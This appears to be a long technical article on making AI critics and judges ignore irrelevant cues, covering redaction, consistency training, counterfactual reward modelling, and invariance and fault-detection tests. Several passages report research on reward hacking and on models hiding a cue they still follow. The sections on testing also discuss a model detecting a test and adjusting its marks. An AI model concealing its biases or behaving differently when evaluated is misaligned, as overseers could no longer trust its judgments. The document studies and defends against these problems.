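|---|---|
| A file called "Okafor_draft4_scored6.docx" | A file called "submission.txt" |
| "By Ada Okafor, Harvard University" | Nothing |
| "In our earlier work [12], we showed that the coating cracks at 80°C." | "Earlier work [12] showed that the coating cracks at 80°C." |
| "We thank our colleagues at Harvard for their advice." | Nothing |
| "You gave the last draft 6 out of 10. I'm sure this one is better!" | "How well do the methods and arguments support the conclusions?" |

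The byline is deleted, not replaced with a label such as "author unknown", because the label itself can affect a score. Reference 12 stays in the bibliography, where Okafor's name looks like any other cited researcher's. Deleting the reference would hide evidence the critic may need to check the claim about cracking.

Find-and-replace software is safer than a language model for removing information from the work itself. A model asked to remove an author's name from a story might also fix the commas, and the critic would then judge a better story than the author wrote. If the edit requires a model, the developer can compare the two versions word by word and reject any changes beyond the removal.

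The log makes the judgment easier to check. A model's explanation of its score may leave out a cue that influenced it, but anyone can read the redacted prompt and see whether the cue was there. If the developer keeps the original prompt, they can run it later to measure the cue's effect. With staged disclosure, the blind verdict is already on record.

Redaction adds little overhead if the critic only ever sees the redacted version, because that still takes one call. In Christian and Mazor's arrangement, one model queries another before answering, which takes at least two calls and makes the user wait longer.

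### What gives an author away

Removing a name doesn't always hide who someone is. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in the prompts it wrote for its copy. But when it had been told to ignore these facts, it still used gendered pronouns in 33% of the prompts, and Qwen did so in 78%. Software can search for "she" and "his", but in a story it has to distinguish the author from the characters, because changing a character's pronouns would damage the work.

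Self-citation is harder to disguise. The phrase "our earlier work" is easy to change, but a bibliography in which nine of twenty entries share an author is still a strong hint about who wrote the paper.

The topic can be an even stronger clue to who wrote a work. If only one research group runs a certain telescope, a paper based on its data almost identifies its authors, and reviewers need to know where the data came from. A memoir about growing up in a fishing village similarly reveals something about its author. These clues are part of the content, so redacting them removes some of the work.

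A text's style can reveal its author even when no single sentence does. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) note in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* that a cue can be spread across a text instead of confined to words that software can delete, and that language models are good at detecting such cues. Chae and colleagues' program could often identify which model had chosen a set of story ingredients, even though the models had not written the sentences they chose from.

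Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, asked models which of two unlabelled answers was their own. GPT-OSS 20B was right 76% of the time, Kimi K2 67%, GLM-4.5-Air 46% and Mistral Small 8%. Mistral's score is far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that it tended to pick the other model's answer or did not choose consistently. Because the models differ so much, a developer should use the same model that will serve as the critic to check whether authorship leaks through, and do so in a separate call.

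Human reviewers can miss even strong clues. When Peters and Ceci resubmitted published papers under false names, reviewers didn't recognise most of them. However, this measures how well reviewers recognised a paper rather than its author, and the false names may have misled them.

An imperfect disguise can still reduce bias. Suppose a critic adds d points when it thinks a paper comes from a famous university, half of all papers do, and the critic guesses correctly with probability p for both kinds of paper. The famous university's papers gain p × d on average, while the others gain (1 − p) × d. The remaining bias is the difference:

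p × d − (1 − p) × d = (2p − 1) × d

When p is 0.75 and d is 0.4, the bias falls from 0.4 to 0.2 points. It disappears only at p = 0.5, when the critic is guessing at random. Even then, any paper the critic wrongly links to the famous university gets an undeserved 0.4 points.

### Disguising a model's own writing

The same reasoning applies to self-preference. If a model favours its own work because it recognises the style, changing the style should reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng tested this by asking models questions about long stories and articles, where each question had a known right answer. Models chose an answer and gave a reason, and a judge then compared its own response with another model's. The researchers looked closely at the cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the other model's was right.

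A separate model replaced two words in the judge's response with synonyms. The table shows how often four judges then chose the right answer.

| Judge | Original wording | Two words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% |

The synonyms do not seem to have made the responses worse. Thirty human annotators compared 500 of the edited responses with the originals and found no difference in quality. When the models judged responses that neither model had written, the same word changes affected their choices much less.

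The improvement is modest, however, and three of the four judges still chose the wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. The synonyms can also make a judge less likely to choose its own response when that response is right. Across all cases with one right answer, six of the nine judges became more accurate, but DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points.

Mahbub and Feng then tried a stronger disguise by having the judge paraphrase the other model's response, so that both responses would be in the judge's own style. This made the judges recognise and prefer their own responses more often, not less. Their explanation is that once the style was the same, the judges chose the answer they agreed with. A model that has misread a story will probably misread it again as a judge, and will then favour its own wrong answer even if it has no bias towards its own writing.

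Disguising the text cannremove that kind of preference, which comes from what the model judges to be right. A different model may judge differently, so Mahbub and Feng recommend that no model judge its own work and that several judges decide by majority vote. For creative writing, the equivalent of a wrong answer might be a preference for neat endings, which a model would presumably show in both writing and judging stories.

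### Training on matched prompts

Training the critic may help with cues that software can't remove, such as a writer's style or an opinion built into a question. It is harder than redaction because the developer needs a model they can retrain and may have to repeat the training whenever they switch models.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, taught models to give the same reply with and without a cue. They started with a plain question and recorded the model's reply. They then added a sentence in which the user favoured a wrong answer, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", and trained the model to give its original reply to this longer prompt. The training minimises

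loss = −ln P(original reply | prompt with the cue)

The target answer comes from the plain prompt, so nobody has to write one. For a one-word answer, the loss is 1.61 if the model gives that word a probability of 0.2, and 0.22 if it gives it 0.8. Lowering the loss therefore makes the model answer as if the cue were absent.

Irpan and colleagues also tried matching the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading a prompt, instead of its replies. They tested both methods on general-knowledge questions with a user's wrong suggestion added. The table shows how often the models avoided the suggested answer.

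| Model | Before training | After matching replies | After matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Training on replies did little harm to the models' knowledge. Gemini's accuracy on the plain questions fell from 90.3% to 89.1%, and the larger Gemma models became slightly more accurate. But the replies had to be the model's own. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on old replies from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy fell to 66.4% and it followed the user's wrong suggestions more often than before.

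This training makes a critic consistent but doesn't make it accurate. If the critic is too generous to every romance, it will learn to be just as generous when the author's name is present. The developer also has to choose which cues the critic should ignore, and the critic may learn to ignore more than intended.

Consistency training can make a sycophantic model worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven kinds of consistency training, including both methods above, to models they had trained to misbehave. In models trained to confirm users' wrong arithmetic, each method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it. An ordinary critic is probably less sycophantic than these models, but a developer should check that its replies to the plain prompts are good before training on them.

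A model may also stop mentioning a cue that it still follows. Imran and colleagues trained two models to match whole replies and found that, when a cue still changed the answer, the trained models mentioned it less often. This would make the bias harder for a person to spot.

Their alternative, rate matching, controls only how often the model behaves in a certain way. Suppose a model chooses the answer a user suggested in 40% of its replies, but chooses it in only 5% when there is no suggestion. The training rewards each reply to the prompt with the suggestion according to

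reward = −(0.40 − 0.05) × (T − 0.40)

where T is 1 if the reply follows the suggestion and 0 if it doesn't. Following it earns −0.21 and not following it earns +0.14. The reward shrinks to zero as the two rates become equal. It doesn't depend on the rest of the reply, so the model can still say that it noticed the suggestion.

Imran and colleagues trained the models with one type of cue and tested them on five others. Rate matching reduced the influence of these new cues on both models, while matching whole replies reduced it on only one. Rate matching also largely preserved the models' mentions of the cues, although one model mentioned the cue from its training less often. It worked with only 64 questions, compared with about 2,000 for matching replies, but the model had to answer each question 128 times with the cue and 128 times without it, for a total of 16,384 answers.

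Training a critic to repeat its whole reply would remove the extra explanation that helps a beginner. A developer could instead use rate matching on the score alone and let the advice vary.

### Rewards that ignore a cue

Developers can also train the preference model, often called a reward model, to ignore a cue. This model is an AI critic that returns a single number, and it can learn irrelevant patterns from the comparisons it trains on. For example, if people often preferred answers with bullet points, it may start to reward bullet points even when they don't improve the answer.

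*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a remedy that uses two kinds of counterfactual pairs. In some, a language model changes a quality that matters, such as accuracy, and the label says which answer is better. Others differ only in ways that shouldn't matter, and the label says they are tied. In the usual mathematical model of such comparisons, the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 depends on their rewards, r₁ and r₂:

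P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A tie sets this probability to 0.5, which requires r₁ and r₂ to be equal. Training on ties therefore makes the reward model ignore the differences between tied responses. The other pairs are needed to keep it sensitive to other differences, because a model trained only on ties could fit them by giving every response the same score.

The method makes tied pairs easily by taking two answers to one question and attaching them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is useful there, so the reward model learns not to reward bullet points when the content is irrelevant. Pairs that differ in only one quality are harder to make, because a language model asked to make a story less vivid may also make it shorter. The reward model could then learn to reward length.

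*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds counterfactual invariance to reward model training and reports less sycophancy, discrimination and preference for long answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the model's internal representation into a part that should affect the reward and a part that should not. The resulting model's average reward hardly varied with the length of mathematical answers, with a standard deviation of 0.03 between length groups. This is good if the longer answers were no better, but a reward model for essays should not ignore length when the extra paragraphs contain the evidence.

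### Resisting pressure and accepting evidence

A critic that never changed its mind would pass any test of resistance to pressure, but it would also reject good corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* describes training Llama 3.1 8B to keep its correct answers when a user disagreed without offering evidence. On a set of fact-checking questions, the share of correct answers it abandoned fell by 32.9 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected when shown good evidence fell by 53.7 points.

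Training for both goals together helped, but it failed to improve both in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Newer models show a similar pattern without special training. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus also adopted only 27% of suggestions from a credible source, compared with 98% for Sonnet.

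*Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) scored models on both resistance to pressure and response to evidence. The prompt in each puzzle states how reliable each piece of evidence is, so the correct probability follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose the evidence favours answer A over answer B by 3 to 1, and the user says B. If the user is right 80% of the time, the odds for A become 3 × (0.2 / 0.8) = 0.75, and the model should switch to B. If the user is right only half the time, the disagreement is pressure but not evidence, so the odds stay at 3 and the model should keep A.

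Yang and Yeung's main method, which they call a clamp, works without retraining the model. It first runs the model on a version of the prompt without the pressure and records the activations in the late layers, where the model's answer becomes fixed. It then runs the original prompt and replaces the activations in those layers with the recorded ones. The table compares the clamp with other methods on Qwen2.5 7B, using a score on which 1 is perfect.

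| Method | Resists pressure | Responds to evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Training to resist pressure only | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Clamp with a second run | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained module that needs only one run | 0.73 | 0.97 |

Training for resistance alone produced a model that almost never changed its answer. The clamp achieved both goals, but it needs access to the model's activations and a version of the prompt that keeps the evidence and removes the pressure. A developer who has that version could use the model's answer to it instead. Yang and Yeung therefore present the perfect score as an upper limit rather than a finished product. The one-run module doesn't need the second prompt, but it was less resistant, and they tested it on only 50 cases.

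The clamp also worked on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Three models gave in to insistent users between 58% and 90% of the time without it, and never with it. All three also accepted reliable corrections more often with the clamp. These models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than leading models have, so the method may not work as well on a current critic.

Nearly all of these experiments used questions with right answers, and flattery about a poem may work differently. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* identified 1,000 weights in each of two small models that helped cause them to give in on factual questions. Removing these weights reduced that behaviour, but the paper found no consistent evidence that excessive praise depended on the same mechanism. Training a critic to defend correct answers may therefore not stop it from overpraising poems.

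## Testing whether the critic's judgment stays the same

After hiding a cue from a critic or training the critic to ignore it, a developer still has to check that the cue no longer affects the critic's judgment. The basic check is to compare counterfactual pairs, but this requires defining precisely what should stay the same.

### What invariance means

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a formal definition. Call the cue Z, and let X(z) be the whole input as it would have been if the cue had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A critic f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

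f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

For Popov's exam answer, z could be the neutral filename and z′ the one that named Claude. The definition covers every value of the cue, so a critic that gives the answer the same mark when the filename names Claude or Gemini, but a lower mark when it names Chen, is not invariant to the filename.

The definition treats f as a fixed function of its input, but a language model's marks for the same input vary between calls. A tester can define f as the average mark over many calls, or use a stricter test that compares the probability of every mark. Suppose an essay always gets 6 under one name, and gets 5 or 7 with equal probability under a second name. Both averages are 6, but if the pass mark is 6, the essay fails half the time under the second name.

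A critic can be invariant to writers' experience and still give new and experienced writers different average scores. Suppose new writers submit stories worth 5 on average and experienced writers submit stories worth 6. A critic that ignores experience will correctly give the two groups different averages. Taking a point off every story by an experienced writer would make the averages equal, but the critic's scores would then depend on experience.

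Someone testing the effect of a filename can give the critic the same work under two filenames. When nobody can make such counterfactual pairs, comparing groups of works can still help. Veitch and colleagues prove that if a work's quality affects its text, and not the reverse, an invariant critic gives both groups the same distribution of scores among works of equal quality. But a critic can meet this condition without being invariant, because changes in individual works' scores can cancel out within a group.

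Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) propose a broader idea in *Counterfactual Fairness*. They call a decision about someone fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group, with everything that group membership affects changed as well. In one of their examples, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of a certain race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars is unfair to them even if it never asks about race.

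An AI critic that marks down harmless phrases from the writer's first language can also pass a test that changes only the name on the essay, because the sentences stay the same. A test of counterfactual fairness would need the essay that the same person would have written if they had grown up speaking English. Nobody can collect that essay, so researchers have to assume a causal model.

Silva (2024) shows in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that much depends on that model. He constructs a score that measures how far someone is above or below their own group's average, in units of that group's spread. Both groups then have the same distribution of scores. Whether the score is counterfactually fair depends on how closely each person's result matches the one they would have had in the other group, which researchers cannot determine from the data.

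Veitch and colleagues treat invariance and counterfactual fairness as equivalent when the cue is an attribute such as race or sex. The test below is narrower because it changes only the information the critic receives about the writer.

### Running the test

1. Choose the cues, and collect real works of the kind the critic will judge, including some near the pass mark.
2. Make copies of each work that differ in only one cue, and include a copy without the cue.
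3. Before collecting any scores, write down which copies to compare, how large a shift would matter and how to analyse the results.
4. Send each copy to the critic many times, in random order and with a fresh context for every call.
5. Average the calls for each copy, calculate the shift for each work, and treat the works, not the calls, as the sample.
6. Plant faults in some copies and check whether the critic notices them.

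Writing the plan down first protects against false alarms. If a tester runs independent tests on 20 harmless cues, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Random order matters because the model may change during the test. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, notes that providers update some models without renaming them. If a tester ran all the files with neutral names on Monday and the rest on Tuesday, an update between the two runs could look like an effect of the filename.

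Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, used the bootstrap to estimate how much their result depended on which papers they happened to choose. They drew a new sample from their set of papers 2,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the result each time. A wider spread in these results means that the choice of papers mattered more.

### Four measures

Suppose that adding an author's name changes the average marks of four stories, and that a story needs 6 to pass.

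| Story | Without the name | With the name | Shift | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.8 | 6.3 | +0.5 | Changes to a pass |
| B | 6.2 | 5.7 | −0.5 | Changes to a fail |
| C | 7.5 | 8.0 | +0.5 | Still a pass |
| D | 4.5 | 4.0 | −0.5 | Still a fail |

The average signed shift is (0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5) / 4 = 0, which makes the critic look fair. The average absolute shift, which ignores the minus signs, is 0.5. Comparing pass rates would also miss the bias, because two stories pass with the name and two pass without it, even though half of the decisions flip.

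| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average signed shift | Average the shifts, keeping their signs | Opposite shifts that cancel |
| Average absolute shift | Average the sizes of the shifts | The direction of the bias |
| Share of decisions that flip | Count the works whose decision changes | Shifts far from the pass mark |
| Sensitivity to planted faults | Count the faults that the critic reports or marks down | Any effect of the cue |

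Researchers should state how large a change counts as a flip, because they use different thresholds. Li and colleagues, who tested the effect of showing judges a model answer, counted every change of mark. When they replaced the marks 1 to 5 with Roman numerals, 16% to 52% of marks changed, depending on the judge and the set of tasks. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) counted only shifts of more than 2 points, and separately counted how often the score moved in the direction of a changed label.

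Noise makes the absolute shift and the flip rate larger than zero even when the cue has no effect. Suppose marks for the same input have a standard deviation of 0.54. With one call per version, the difference between two marks has a standard deviation of 0.54 × √2 = 0.76 and an average size of about 0.6 points. With 152 calls per version, the average size of the difference between the two mean marks falls to 0.05. A story that passes in 60% of calls will seem to flip in 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of comparisons between single calls. A tester can measure the effect of noise by running the same version twice and comparing the two sets of marks.

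A critic that gives every work a 7 is perfectly invariant, with no shifts and no flips, but its scores are useless. Of the four measures, only sensitivity detects this problem.

### Six filenames and three current models

Popov's experiment shows most of this procedure in practice, but it did not include planted faults. Besides the exam answer, he used an overview of junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate and part of a book for general readers. He had written all four texts himself and never put them online, so they could not have been in the models' training data. He also chose texts that were not very good, to leave room for higher marks.

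Popov gave each text six filenames, one neutral and the others naming Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as the source. The judges were GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Popov registered his hypotheses in advance, randomised the order and made every call a separate conversation.

To decide how many calls to make, he ran a pilot on another model, whose marks had a standard deviation of 0.536 after he accounted for the text and filename. He wanted a 90% chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 points, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of calls needed for each filename is

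N = k × σ² × (1.960 + 1.282)² / Δ²

Here σ is 0.536 and Δ is 0.1. The numbers 1.960 and 1.282 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 90% chance. The factor k is the sum of the squared weights in the comparison. When a tester compares one filename with the average of two others, the weights are 1, −½ and −½, so k is 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 1.5. Therefore

N = 1.5 × 0.2873 × 10.51 / 0.01 ≈ 453

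Spread over four texts, this means 114 repetitions per text and filename. Comparing only two filenames makes k equal to 2 and requires 151 repetitions. Popov ran 152, which gave 3 × 4 × 6 × 152 = 10,944 marks for about $36.

The table shows the average shifts in points, with the range across the four texts in brackets.

| Comparison | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
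| AI names, compared with the neutral and Sergey files | −0.09 (−0.23 to −0.02) | +0.12 (−0.15 to +0.23) | −0.20 (−0.35 to −0.07) |
| Judge's own family, compared with rival AIs | −0.04 (−0.14 to +0.03) | −0.10 (−0.56 to +0.75) | +0.05 (+0.03 to +0.07) |
| Rival AIs, compared with neutral | −0.02 (−0.12 to +0.05) | +0.28 (−0.11 to +0.77) | −0.18 (−0.28 to −0.01) |
| Chen, compared with Sergey | 0.00 (−0.08 to +0.07) | −0.05 (−0.28 to +0.22) | −0.05 (−0.35 to +0.24) |

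The average shifts are small, though most are too large to be due to noise between calls. The shifts for single texts are often much larger. Naming Claude instead of a rival lowered Sonnet's marks for the book by 0.56 points and for the chess overview by 0.49, but raised its marks for the exam answer by 0.75. Sonnet's average signed shift in this comparison was −0.10, while its average absolute shift was 0.47.

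A half-point shift matters more than it might seem to on a 0-to-10 scale, because the models used only a small part of that range. Sonnet's highest and lowest average scores for a text were 1.9 points apart. Changing the book's filename could move its average score from Sonnet by 0.85 points, or 44% of that gap.

The 152 repetitions make these results precise only for the four texts Popov used. For example, naming a rival AI raised Sonnet's marks by 0.28 points on average, with a standard error of 0.015, but the shifts for the four texts were −0.11, +0.52, +0.77 and −0.07. If the four texts are treated as a sample of those Sonnet might judge, the standard error is about 0.22. The average shift for other texts could then plausibly be anywhere from −0.4 to +1.0, a range that only testing more texts can narrow.

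Popov's second study therefore used 90 texts, with 12 calls for each version. Three AI models each wrote one text for each of 30 briefs, which covered academic writing, essays and reports. He added two filenames, one with Catherine's name in it and one ending in "v2". He collected 25,920 marks in total. For his main tests he treated the briefs as the sample, because texts written to the same brief have a lot in common.

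All three judges now gave files with AI names lower marks than files with human names, by 0.11 to 0.13 points. In the first study, Sonnet had seemed to favour AI names. Part of the difference arises because the first study's baseline included the neutral filename, which Sonnet had marked lower on average than any named file.

Popov also split the variation due to filenames into a part that was the same for every text and a part that differed between texts. The first part made up 64% of the variation for Sol, 63% for Argon and only 18% for Sonnet. Subtracting a fixed number of points for each filename would therefore leave most of Sonnet's bias in place.

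Some bias remained even with neutral filenames. Sol scored texts from its own family of models 0.34 points higher than their quality and Sol's leniency would predict, and Argon scored its family's texts 0.55 points higher. Sonnet scored its family's texts 0.28 points lower.

The way a text reaches the model can also affect the result. In Popov's check with a different setup, the effect of naming Claude disappeared or reversed, and the marks themselves changed. Sonnet's average for the exam answer with a neutral filename rose from 3.56 to 5.57 when the text was still in the prompt, about three times the original effect of the filename. Developers should repeat the test whenever they change the surrounding software.

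### What can spoil a test

A tester who changes several cues at once can't tell which one had the effect. A file called "Chen_v7" adds both a name and a hint that there were six earlier drafts. Kapetanovic and colleagues' note about earlier scores had a similar problem. A tester who cares about both cues can make four versions of each file: one with neither cue, one with only the name, one with only the draft number, and one with both.

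Scores near the top of the scale can hide a bias. If a cue would normally add 0.5 points, a story that already scores 9.8 out of 10 can gain only 0.2. The tester might wrongly conclude that the critic is fairer to good stories.

A model might also detect the test. If it sees the same essay under the names Chen and Sergey in one conversation, it can easily infer what is being tested and give equal marks. Separate calls prevent this comparison, but an odd filename or a prompt that mentions bias could still reveal the test, so testers should use names and requests like those of real users. They can also run a small check during ordinary use by showing or hiding the cue at random for real submissions and comparing the average marks.

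An edit that should be harmless may change the meaning. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted to lengthen scientific claims without making them stronger. The model that wrote the edits added phrases such as "in practice" and "as is well known", which assert things the evidence did not show, even though they look like padding. For 67% of the first batch of 46 edits, most of the human readers thought that one version claimed more than the other. Three revisions of the instructions did not fix this, but a program that rejected a fixed list of phrases cut the figure to 11%.

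Even people can disagree about which edits are harmless. After Chen and colleagues added the filter, one reader still thought explaining a term more precisely usually changed the claim, while the other two almost never thought so. The researchers excluded these edits from their results. A tester who kept them would have blamed the judges for reacting to changes that careful readers also noticed.

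### Rewriting a text twice

Replacing a filename requires no rewriting, but changing a feature such as length or tone means rewriting the text. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied how such features affect reward models, the critics that score answers during training. They asked GPT-4o to change only one feature of a text, but it often corrected spelling mistakes too. The difference in score between the original and the rewrite then includes the effect of better spelling as well as the effect of the feature.

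Their solution is to ask for a second rewrite that changes the feature back, and then compare the two rewrites. They tested this on film reviews using a feature that should not matter, namely whether the review starts with a vowel. They also added spelling mistakes to the reviews that did. One review got these rewards:

| Version | Starts with a vowel? | Spelling mistakes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
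| Original | Yes | Many | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | None | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | None | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. The two rewrites have the same reward, which correctly suggests that it has no effect. As Reber and colleagues added more mistakes, the estimate from a single rewrite became less accurate, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero.

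This method assumes that the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of the feature. For example, if GPT-4o corrected spelling only when making a review more positive, the effect of those corrections would not cancel out in a test of tone.

On real reward models, the method gave much smaller estimates of length's effect than a simple comparison of long and short answers did, so some of the apparent preference for long answers may be due to other differences between the answers.

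Other researchers limit the edits instead. *DynaCF* (2026) makes them with fixed rules, keeps only versions close to the original, and requires edits to mathematics and code to preserve details such as numbers. *RewardExplainer* (2026) first finds the passage that needs to change, then has two language models rate the edit from 1 to 10 for how well it changes the feature while preserving everything else. Rules are safer for simple changes, but a change such as making a story more melancholy requires a language model. The tester should read a sample of that model's edits, because a model that grades them may miss the same side effects as the model that made them.

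### Does the critic notice faults?

Chen and colleagues measured invariance and sensitivity in the same judges. Invariance was the share of harmless edits after which a judge kept its verdict, and sensitivity was the share of meaningful edits after which it changed its verdict. They prove that neither number limits the other. A critic that always gives the same verdict scores 1 for invariance and 0 for sensitivity, and one that changes its verdict after every edit scores 0 and 1. The two scores average 0.5 for either critic, so a tester should report them separately.

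The seven judges in the experiment decided whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. Human readers decided which edits made a claim go too far. On average, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed them after only 31.9% of meaningful ones. They changed their verdicts after 44.5% of the edits that widened a claim with a stronger quantifier, such as "all" instead of "some", but after 21.0% of those that removed a hedge such as "may". Most of the judges were small, inexpensive models, so the best current critics may do better. The most sensitive of the seven, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after 56.1% of the meaningful edits.

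Two older models came close to giving every paper a 7. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large gave average scores between 7.0 and 7.2 to clearly rejected, borderline and clearly accepted papers when they saw only the text, without authors' names. Human reviewers' averages for the same groups ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. The authors' prestige barely affected the models' scores, but the models found only 12.1% of the planted errors. A one-sentence instruction to check the paper's claims raised this to 22.2%.

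A score can also change because a critic reacts to any edit at all. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) therefore took 133 papers and compared edits that damaged their reasoning, such as turning a correlation into a cause, with edits that changed only spelling, grammar or layout. The damaged reasoning should have led to harsher reviews, but none of the 12 AI reviewers showed a significant difference between the two kinds of edits in score, tone or attention to soundness.

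To check that their test worked, Dycke and Gurevych added an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the planted fault and lowered its score. The test easily detected the difference. They also had people check a sample of the damaging edits, and about 90% did make the paper less sound.

Even when the edits were harmless, reviews of the original and edited paper shared only 27% to 57% of their points, depending on the AI reviewer. A test of whether a cue changes a critic's comments therefore needs a baseline for comments as well as for scores.

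Newer models find many more faults, at least when researchers count the planted errors that reviews mention. Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 papers posted online in April and July 2026, after the models' training data ended. The errors had three levels of severity, from a small mismatch between two numbers to percentages that added up to more than 100. The table shows the percentage of errors that each of three models found when given a one-sentence request for a review and when given detailed instructions.

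| Model | Astrophysics, short request | Astrophysics, detailed | Machine learning, short request | Machine learning, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 | 61.3 | 63.9 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 | 53.3 | 43.9 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 | 37.3 | 11.1 | 51.1 |

The instructions made a large difference for two of the models in both fields, so a developer should measure sensitivity with the same prompt the critic will use. Some of the planted errors should be subtle, because even a weak critic may notice blatant ones.

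A sensitivity test also needs copies without planted faults, since a critic that complains about everything will find many of the planted ones. Zubeldia and colleagues checked the complaints about their unaltered papers and found that, for most systems, fewer than 10% were clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable. Among those made by the stronger systems, 30% were false for astrophysics papers and 67% for machine learning papers.

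Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of them and the worst found 30, but the systems that found more errors also tended to make more comments, and Litvak did not measure false alarms. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were omissions, such as a missing statement that the authors had reported every measure. A test that only inserts wrong statements would not reveal this weakness.

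Testers can combine both kinds of test by planting a fault in a paper and showing the critic that paper under two different authors' names. This would reveal a critic that gives sound papers the same score under any name but overlooks a famous author's mistakes.

Planting faults in a short story is harder, because few flaws in fiction are objective. A tester could let a character know a secret two scenes before she learns it, or delete the hint that makes the ending believable. A few readers should compare the two versions before the critic sees them, since some may prefer the story without the hint.

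## When the critic needs the context

Whether a missing hint is a fault depends partly on the genre. A detective story that withholds the decisive clue is unfair to its readers, but a ghost story may be better with nothing explained. A critic that doesn't know the genre may notice that a hint is missing but be unable to tell whether that is a mistake.

### Genre, intention and what counts as a fault

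The philosopher Kendall Walton argued in "Categories of Art" (1970) that something similar is true of all art. He imagined a society that has no painting but makes works called guernicas, which all have the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* but differ in how their surfaces rise and fall, like relief maps. Walton thought that Picasso's painting, which looks violent and dynamic to us, might seem cold and lifeless to people in this society because they would see it as an unusually flat guernica.

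He explained this by sorting a work's features into three kinds. Standard features, such as flatness in paintings, help to place a work in its category, and viewers hardly notice them. Variable features differ from one work to the next, and viewers take most of the work's meaning from them. Contra-standard features tend to exclude a work from the category, so they look shocking or wrong. A feature's kind depends on the category. Characters without inner lives are standard in a fairy tale, but in a realistic short story they are probably a fault.

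Walton thought viewers need a reason to see a work in one category rather than another, and he gave four: the work has many of the category's standard features, it is better when seen that way, the artist intended people to see it that way, and the artist's society recognised the category. The last two concern the work's origins, which nobody can discover just by looking at it.

In "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946), William Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued against relying on an author's intention. They compared judging a poem to judging a pudding, which either works or doesn't, whatever the cook intended. If the poet succeeded, the poem itself shows what they were trying to do. If they failed, a critic has to look outside the poem for an intention that never made it into the poem. Wimsatt and Beardsley objected to relying on private evidence, such as the poet's letters, but they allowed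 critics to use public knowledge, such as what the words meant when the poet wrote them.

For most work these positions lead to the same practice, because genre is usually public knowledge. A critic can learn that a text is a fairy tale without learning that its author is proud of it. The positions differ over borderline works, such as an overblown love poem that could be sincere or a parody. Walton would count the writer's intention as one reason to read it as a parody, while Wimsatt and Beardsley would look only at the poem and the conventions around it. An AI critic can give feedback on both readings without settling this dispute. It can report that the metaphors are excessive if the poem is sincere, and that if it is a parody, they are funny but the last verse isn't written as one.

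Wimsatt and Beardsley were also writing about how to judge a poem, whereas helping somebody revise one does require knowing the writer's aim.

### Readers, revisions and origins

A correct sentence can still be wrong for its intended readers. "Take 5 mg PO BID" is clear to a nurse, who knows it means by mouth, twice a day, but it is dangerous in a leaflet for patients. A critic that doesn't know who the readers are could call it concise in both cases.

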